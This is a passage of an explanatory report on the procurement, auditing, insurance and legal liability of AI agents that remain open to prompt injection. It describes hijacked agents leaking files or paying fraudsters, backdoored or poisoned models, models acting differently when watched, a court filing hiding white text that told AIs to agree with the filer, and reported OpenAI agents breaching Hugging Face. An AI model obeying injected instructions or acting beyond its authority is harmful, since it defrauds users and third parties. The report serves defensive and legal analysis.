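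Singapore puts more weight on testing and certification. In 2025 CSA extended its cybersecurity certification marks for companies to cover AI, so a buyer can ask for a mark instead of writing its own requirements. IMDA's starter kit for testing language model applications covers four risks, including vulnerability to adversarial prompts. IMDA has also run a pilot that paired specialist testing firms with organisations using generative AI. Testing a finished application gives a buyer better evidence than testing the model alone, because the harm depends on the tools connected to the model.

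A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated its model contract clauses for AI in March 2025. The full version covers high-risk systems, a lighter one covers the rest, and both are voluntary. Unlike the other three, EU buyers will soon also be protected by product law. The Cyber Resilience Act requires member states to ensure that public buyers take its security requirements into account when they buy digital products. From December 2027, makers must meet those requirements to sell to anyone in the EU, so even a town council that lacks the expertise to negotiate over an agent's default access will get some protection.

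### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. If researchers find a dangerous flaw in a widely used component, a company with these lists can identify every affected product within minutes. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to keep one, while in the United States OMB lets each agency decide whether to ask for one.

The G7's cybersecurity working group has been adapting the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software, to AI, with Germany and Italy leading the work. A list for an AI system would identify its models and datasets as well as its ordinary software. The group published a shared vision in 2025, and the Five Eyes guidance on agents refers readers to the G7's work.

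If someone discovers a backdoor in a particular model file, a buyer can consult such a list to find out which of its products use that file. The list can also show that two agents from different sellers rely on the same model, which would make either a poor check on the other.

The list identifies an agent's model and version, but a buyer cannot tell from it how the model behaves, such as how often it follows injected instructions. A list of datasets may not reveal poisoned material, which could be a few pages among billions. Permissions are also missing, because customers set many of them after the sale. Two companies could therefore have identical lists for the same agent even if one lets it read a public inbox and the other lets it run the payroll.

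Hosted models add a practical difficulty because the developer can replace the model on its servers overnight. For cloud services in general, OMB's memorandum sensibly suggests asking for a list that describes the system running in production. A buyer of an agent could ask for an updated list each time the model changes, and repeat its tests when the list arrives.

### The White House Accord and its auditors

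Contracts work only for buyers with bargaining power, and even a government department may not know how to test an agent. An outside auditor can do the testing once for many customers. Johnson reports that the October 2026 practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA encourage developers to work with "independent, external auditors". Johnson also quotes critics who say that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and who ask why the companies don't hire established security firms. Part of the reason may be that a firm skilled at finding intruders in a network does not necessarily know how to test whether a model behaves differently when it is being watched.

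Some developers have now promised to hire auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

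Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due to start. Until the standards are set, auditors can study a company's systems and records but can't determine whether it meets them.

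The accord also imposes no legal penalty on a company that misses a deadline or chooses a lenient auditor. It covers only developers, so if a hospital connects a language model to its own appointment system, the developer's auditor will never examine the combined system.

### Executive order 14409 and mandatory testing

The president's June order on frontier models, number 14409, provides a different kind of outside check. The director of the NSA uses the secret benchmark, which measures models' cyber abilities, to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Participating developers are then asked to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which include critical infrastructure companies.

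Mingyan Liu objects in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch its mistakes. The order also gives no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors, and that NIST publish criteria for partners. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

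Liu argues that these centres would be impartial because their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. They would be less independent of the government than of the companies, since the department that would appoint them also includes the NSA. They would still be better than a single agency checking its own work.

The buyer of an agent would learn little about prompt injection from a favourable result under the order, because the benchmark measures what a model could do to other people's computers. A model too weak to break into a bank may still be very easy to hijack, and once hijacked it can send out every file it has access to.

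In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release. Companies that released a system without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The requirement would cover developers that decline to join voluntary schemes, which are probably the ones most in need of testing. But the bill targets catastrophic risks such as loss of control, so its testers would treat an office assistant leaking a contract as a minor matter.

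### What an auditor can certify

Auditors cannot honestly certify that an agent is immune to prompt injection, but they can certify narrower claims. How much confidence those claims deserve depends on whether they rely on ordinary software or on the model's behaviour.

Claims about deterministic safeguards are the easiest to verify. To check that a procurement agent cannot pay unverified accounts, an auditor can send requests directly to the payment system, without the model, and read the code that rejects them. If the rejection doesn't depend on the model's output, it will also hold against future attacks on the model.

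Claims about the model's resistance to attack are statistical. If an auditor sends an agent 299 malicious emails and none succeeds, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%, provided the emails are a random sample of the attacks the agent will face. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence would take 2,995 emails with no successes. Because real attackers do not send random samples, the certificate should also describe the attacks and the effort behind them. For example, it could state that no attack succeeded in 40 hours of work by three specialists, which is more informative to a buyer than "passed".

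An auditor can also check how the organisation handles the remaining risk, by looking for a written estimate of the worst loss, the name of the person who accepted the risk, and evidence that this person knew what the agent could access. Such an audit can be done well even if the flaw is permanent. It can also become a formality, because a company may carefully document a risk that it should have refused.

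These certificates can go out of date quickly. Accountants who review service companies' controls already distinguish reports that cover a single day from those that cover a period of months, and the longer kind suits agents better. Even then, the certificate should name the model version, tools and permissions that the auditor examined. If the operator later connects an audited email agent to a payment system, the certificate no longer describes the agent in use.

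Money can also distort an audit, because companies normally choose and pay their own auditors, who may want to be hired again. A buyer can reduce this problem by naming acceptable auditors in the contract and requiring the seller to hand over the full report, including the attacks that worked. The seller may reasonably ask the buyer to keep those attacks secret, since others could use them against other customers' agents.

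## Liability for a known risk that cannot be removed

An audit may show that a company knew an attacker could hijack its agent and accepted the risk in writing. If someone then uses the agent to steal $5 million, who pays still depends on the legal basis of the claim. A court considers how carefully the defendant behaved in a negligence claim, and how safe the product was in a product liability claim. Under strict liability, a defendant may have to pay even after taking every reasonable precaution. The fact that nobody can fix the model affects each of these claims differently.

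### Negligence and the cost of precautions

A person who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. US courts sometimes judge reasonable care by a test from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

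B < P × L

Suppose a bookkeeping firm uses an agent to pay suppliers from its clients' accounts. Having staff approve the payments would cost $40,000 a year and remove a 2% yearly chance of losing $5 million. The expected loss is 0.02 × $5 million, or $100,000 a year. Approvals cost less than half that, so a firm that skips them is probably negligent.

The test applies only to precautions that someone could have taken. The firm could not have bought a model immune to prompt injection, so a court would not blame it for not having one. The clients' lawyers would ask why an agent that reads strangers' emails had unsupervised access to $5 million. The firm's evidence that it could not fix the model would also support their argument that it should have limited what the agent could do.

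The result depends on estimates that both sides can dispute. At $40,000 a year, approvals are worth their cost only if they reduce the yearly chance of the loss by at least 0.8 percentage points. If tired reviewers missed two-thirds of the fraudulent payments, approvals would save only about $33,000 a year, and the firm could reasonably omit them. To defend that choice in court, the firm would have to argue that its own staff would have missed too many fraudulent payments to justify the cost.

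Other safeguards also affect whether approvals are worth their cost. Suppose a cap in the payment software costs $10,000 a year and limits the worst loss to $500,000. The expected loss falls to $10,000 a year, so spending another $40,000 on approvals would no longer be worthwhile. A firm that chose the cap can defend omitting approvals much more easily than a firm that chose neither.

The firm may also argue that the thief is responsible for the loss. Courts often reject this argument when the precaution was meant to prevent that crime, and after years of official warnings, the firm would find it hard to claim that nobody could foresee a hijacked agent.

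A greater obstacle for many victims is that courts in the United States and England often refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses caused by negligence. The firm's clients can probably sue because they have a contract with it, but a supplier that goes bankrupt because its payment went to a criminal may have no claim, even if the firm was careless.

### Design defects

Prompt injection affects every copy of an agent, so under US product liability law it would be a design defect rather than a manufacturing defect. In many states, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Some states, including California, also allow a claim that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

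The alternative design does not have to be perfect. If the product is the model alone, a claimant could point to another model available at the time that resisted more attacks, though none resisted them all. If the product is the whole agent, the claimant has better options, such as a payment tool that accepts only verified accounts. The two sides therefore have reason to disagree about whether the product is the model or the whole agent.

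The maker can argue that the alternative would have ruined the product. This argument is weak for a payment agent, which loses little by using a list of verified accounts. It is stronger for a general-purpose agent, because some published defences considerably reduce the number of ordinary tasks an agent can complete.

US courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. Barnes & Thornburg's *How will courts address potential liability against AI companies* describes two attempts to apply liability standards to AI: a lawsuit against X.AI over deepfake images and a Senate bill that would extend product liability to AI tools. Even if software counts as a product, US product liability mainly covers injuries and damage to property other than the product itself, so the bookkeeping firm's clients would probably have to rely on negligence or their contract.

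### Unavoidably unsafe products

US law makes an exception for some useful products that nobody knows how to make safe. The exception comes from a 1965 comment in the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. Under the comment, such a product is not defective if its maker prepares it properly and gives adequate warnings, and if its benefits justify the risk. The main example is the rabies vaccine, which could have terrible side effects but protected people from a disease that was almost always fatal. Courts have applied the exception mostly to medical products.

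The maker of an agent could argue that its product also qualifies, because nobody can make the model immune, customers value the agent and the maker has warned them. But the maker can often keep the payment tool away from the model that reads email, and any harm this would have prevented was avoidable. A vaccine maker, by contrast, cannot separate a vaccine's protection from its side effects.

Agents also differ from vaccines in who bears the risk. A patient who accepts the risk of a vaccine also gets the benefit, but an agent can harm people who never chose to use it, such as the customer who lost a place in the Australian gym class. The exception fits best when an agent needs broad access to be useful and can harm only a user who understands the risk.

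### Strict liability for dangerous activities

A company that uses explosives for demolition generally has to pay for the damage they cause, however careful it was. When US courts decide whether to treat another activity the same way, they consider whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk and whether the activity is common. A more recent version of the Restatement of Torts also requires a highly significant risk of physical harm.

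Strict liability gives companies a reason to consider whether to carry out an activity at all. With the cap in place, the bookkeeping firm's clients still face an expected loss of $10,000 a year. Under a negligence rule, the clients bear that loss because the firm has taken reasonable care, so if the agent saves the firm $5,000 a year after the cost of the cap, the firm gains by using it. Under strict liability, the firm would bear the loss and be better off without the agent.

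Courts are unlikely to impose strict liability for ordinary office agents, as they do for explosives, because the losses are mostly financial and agents are becoming common. Reasonable care also includes restricting an agent's access, which can make the remaining risk small even though the model is still flawed. The case for strict liability would be stronger for an agent that controls equipment in a chemical plant.

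Each side can use the lack of a fix:

| Legal question | Claimant's argument | Defendant's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Knowing that the model was weak, the operator should have limited its access | No precaution could have fixed the model |
| Design defect | The maker should have built safeguards around the model | No immune model existed |
| Unavoidably unsafe product | Limits on access would have avoided the harm | The product was useful, and the maker gave a clear warning |
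| Strict liability | Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Limits on access make the remaining risk small |

A defendant who answers a negligence claim by arguing that no precaution would have helped comes close to admitting one of the conditions for strict liability. A claimant who shows that the harm was easy to prevent strengthens the negligence claim but weakens the argument for strict liability. Courts often let both sides argue in the alternative, but a judge may notice the tension.

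### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products without proof of fault. It covers products placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. A correction in May 2026 fixed the original wording, "after 9 December", which had left products launched on that day under neither directive.

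The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product. According to its preamble, this includes AI systems and software that customers use through the cloud. The email assistant that might escape the Cyber Resilience Act because it runs in a browser would therefore still be a product under the directive. Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

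A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements, and the preamble confirms that a vulnerability can make a product defective. Courts presume a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. From December 2027, breaching the Cyber Resilience Act's ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities could trigger this presumption.

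Other provisions help people harmed by agents. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a manufacturer cannot escape liability by stating in the manual that its assistant may obey hidden instructions. A criminal's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability for a defective product. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The difference between an attack and a control incident therefore matters much less here than in US incident reporting.

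The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But a court can order the maker to disclose evidence, such as an agent's logs, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. According to the preamble, claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works to benefit from this rule.

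Makers also have some protection, because the release of a better product does not by itself make an older one defective. To prove a defect, a claimant needs more than evidence that this year's model resists more attacks than last year's.

### Whether official warnings defeat the main defence

Under the development risk defence, a maker can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the maker knew. The relevant period includes any time the maker still controls the product, for example by supplying updates.

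Official warnings should defeat this defence in most prompt injection cases. BSI described indirect prompt injection in 2023, more than three years before the directive's start date, and a maker cannot rely on not having read the warning. The defence also covers only defects that nobody could discover, and the directive has no exemption for known defects that cannot be repaired.

A 2001 English case under the law that implemented the 1985 directive supports this reading. Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions when suppliers could not screen for the virus. The High Court rejected the defence because doctors already knew that some blood carried the infection. It also found the blood defective, since the public had not accepted that risk. Later English judges gave more weight to whether a risk was avoidable, and the case does not bind EU courts. Most US states, by contrast,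 exempt blood suppliers from strict liability.

A maker could still try to define the defect more narrowly. Suppose an attacker extracts data through a browser feature that no researcher knew could leak it. The maker could argue that it knew about prompt injection in general but not about this route. The claimant would reply that the maker knew outsiders could control the model and should have blocked every destination the user had not approved. Neither argument is certain to win, but the claimant's seems stronger if such blocking was practical.

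The warnings do not prove that an agent is defective, though. A maker can accept that the weakness was well known and argue that the public has no right to expect an agent to be immune to it. A claimant could reply by citing the blood case, in which experts knew about the risk but the public did not. Prompt injection may be similar, since few people who buy an email assistant have read a technical director's blog post about it.

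### Losses outside the directive

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. The table assumes that the agent is defective and that the defect caused the harm.

| What a hijacked agent does | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocks a front door, and a burglar injures the resident | Yes | Personal injury |
| Deletes family photos that have no backup | Yes | Loss of private data |
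| Deletes a freelancer's project files | No | The freelancer uses the data for work |
| Sends a family's savings to a criminal | No | Purely financial loss |
| Publishes someone's private emails | Not by itself | Breach of privacy |
| Pays a company's money to a fraudster | No | The victim is a company, and the loss is financial |

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise reports that businesses selling agents under their own brand will be liable under the directive for harm to people, even when they are not at fault, but not for financial losses. The directive therefore does not cover most of the damage that a procurement agent or an office email assistant could do, and victims have to rely on contracts, negligence or data protection law.

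The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (October 2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers disagree about reviving the rules.

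### Which countries have adopted the directive

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had drafts, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven others had taken first steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. On 4 December, Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

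Delay matters because an individual generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they cannot always read an old statute to cover software. A victim may then have to seek compensation from the state for its failure to act.

The laws will also differ between member states, which may exclude the development risk defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to do so, while Germany's draft keeps the defence except for genetically engineered products. A maker whose agent had an undiscoverable defect could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany.

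### Agency guidance as a standard of care

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners advise organisations to "define legal accountability and risk ownership" for agents in their policies. Such a policy can establish which manager is accountable for an agent, but it cannot take away an outsider's right to sue the company.

The guidance ends with a disclaimer that it is not legal advice and that the agencies accept no liability for losses from relying on it. This protects the agencies if an organisation follows their advice and still suffers an attack, but it does not prevent a court from considering the guidance when an organisation has ignored it.

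In the United States, breaking a safety statute can by itself establish negligence, but departing from voluntary advice cannot. A court may still treat the advice as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. Industry practice is also only evidence. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios that could have warned them of a storm, even though most of the industry did not carry them. An operator therefore cannot count on avoiding liability because its competitors give their agents just as much access.

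Law firms mostly treat the guidance as useful evidence. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) suggests that checking an agent against the risk lists the agencies recommend may help a company create a "defensible record". Bush and Gray's *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (2026) advises companies to assume that some injections will succeed, limit what the AI can reach and document proportionate safeguards. It says courts and regulators are still defining the standard of care. A&O Shearman's *CISA And ASDs ACSC Publish Joint Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) summarises the recommendations without taking a position on liability.

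Courts would probably give some of the recommendations more weight than others. Least privilege and human approval of high-impact actions are well-established measures that agencies in several countries recommend, and a claimant can often show that they would have prevented the loss. The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks is less persuasive, because the same document explains how to secure agents that do riskier work.

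A written record can also hurt the company that keeps it. If the bookkeeping firm's files contain the $100,000 estimate and a decision not to spend $40,000 on approvals, the clients' lawyers have most of what they need to prove their case. The firm is still better off making the estimate, provided it acts on the result.

Standards may also rise before a case reaches court. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warns, according to PYMNTS, that precautions that seem adequate now may look careless once the industry settles on firmer standards. Courts are supposed to judge a decision by what people knew when they made it, but that is difficult years later, when the missing safeguard has become routine.

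### Developer, operator and user

Several companies may share responsibility for a hijacked agent. Under the EU directive, the agent's maker and the model's developer can both be liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The developer is not liable if it proves that the agent's design caused the defect. A developer that had warned about prompt injection would have a good argument against a maker that connected the model to a payment tool despite the warning.

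An operator can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying an agent outside the original maker's control and then putting it into service. Adding a payment tool to an email assistant might count as a substantial modification, as it might under the Cyber Resilience Act.

US courts may hold vendors liable on other grounds. PYMNTS describes a discrimination case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. The court allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday's tool acted as a legal agent of the employers that used it. The case is not about security, but it shows that plaintiffs may be able to sue a vendor as well as its customers.

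Contracts often move the loss back to the customer. Suppose the bookkeeping firm pays $60,000 a year for its agent, under a contract that limits the seller's liability to one year's fees. Even if the seller was at fault for the whole $5 million theft, the firm could recover at most $60,000. The firm would have to pay its clients the remaining $4.94 million unless its contracts with them contained a similar limit. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses their AI agents cause.

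These limits do not bind people outside the contract, and the EU directive bars makers from using them against an injured person. Sellers are also unsure how well the limits will work. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, warned investors of uncertainty about liability, contractual protections and responsibility for what agents do.

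### Insurance

A known risk that nobody can remove may still be insurable, as fires and storms are. Agents are harder to insure because many of them use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms that each have a 2% yearly chance of losing $5 million. It can expect 20 claims a year, costing $100 million. If the losses are independent, premiums of a little over $100,000 per firm should cover the claims in most years. But if an attack that works against one firm works against all of them, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $5 billion about once every 50 years.

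Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for some of its management and professional liability policies.

A company may also lack cover even if its policy has no such exclusion. General liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so they would rarely pay for a stolen bank transfer. Some crime policies cover fraud only when a criminal deceives an employee, and an insurer could argue that an agent is not an employee. Reed Smith advises companies to check their product liability, cyber and technology policies against the new EU directive.

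Insurers could make agents safer by charging lower premiums to policyholders who use deterministic safeguards, which are easier to verify than a model's resistance to attack. A cap on the payments an agent can make would also limit what the insurer owes if the same attack hit every policyholder at once.

### Lawsuits so far

No court judgment or public settlement from 2025 or 2026 appears to have resolved whether a developer or operator is liable for a prompt injection attack on its agent. Existing cases mostly concern people accused of carrying out injections, or agents that misbehaved without an attacker.

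Bush and Gray describe what appears to be the first US decision to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court. In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a man representing himself hid white text in his filings, telling any AI that read them to agree with him. The judge noticed the blank space on a paper copy and, in August 2026, withdrew the man's right to file electronically. In a June 2025 lawsuit, OpenEvidence accused its competitor Doximity of using prompt injection to extract trade secrets. Suing the attacker makes sense when the victim can identify them, but a thief who empties a bank account through a hijacked agent may never be found.

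The main cases about agents' own behaviour concern OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued the company on 29 September 2026 (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law. It also claims that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

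The group also relies on a California law, in force since January 2026, that prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the aim is to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. But the computer crime claim requires OpenAI to have acted "knowingly", and the law does not prove that it did. The law would be less useful after a prompt injection, because the defendant would blame the attacker, not the AI.

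California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on 16 November. According to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the suit calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) reports that the state wants a court order and $2,500 for each proven violation of its unfair competition law. Bonta's argument concerns the environment OpenAI put the models in, so it does not depend on whether anyone could have made them behave. A negligence claim against the bookkeeping firm would similarly concern the access it gave its agent.
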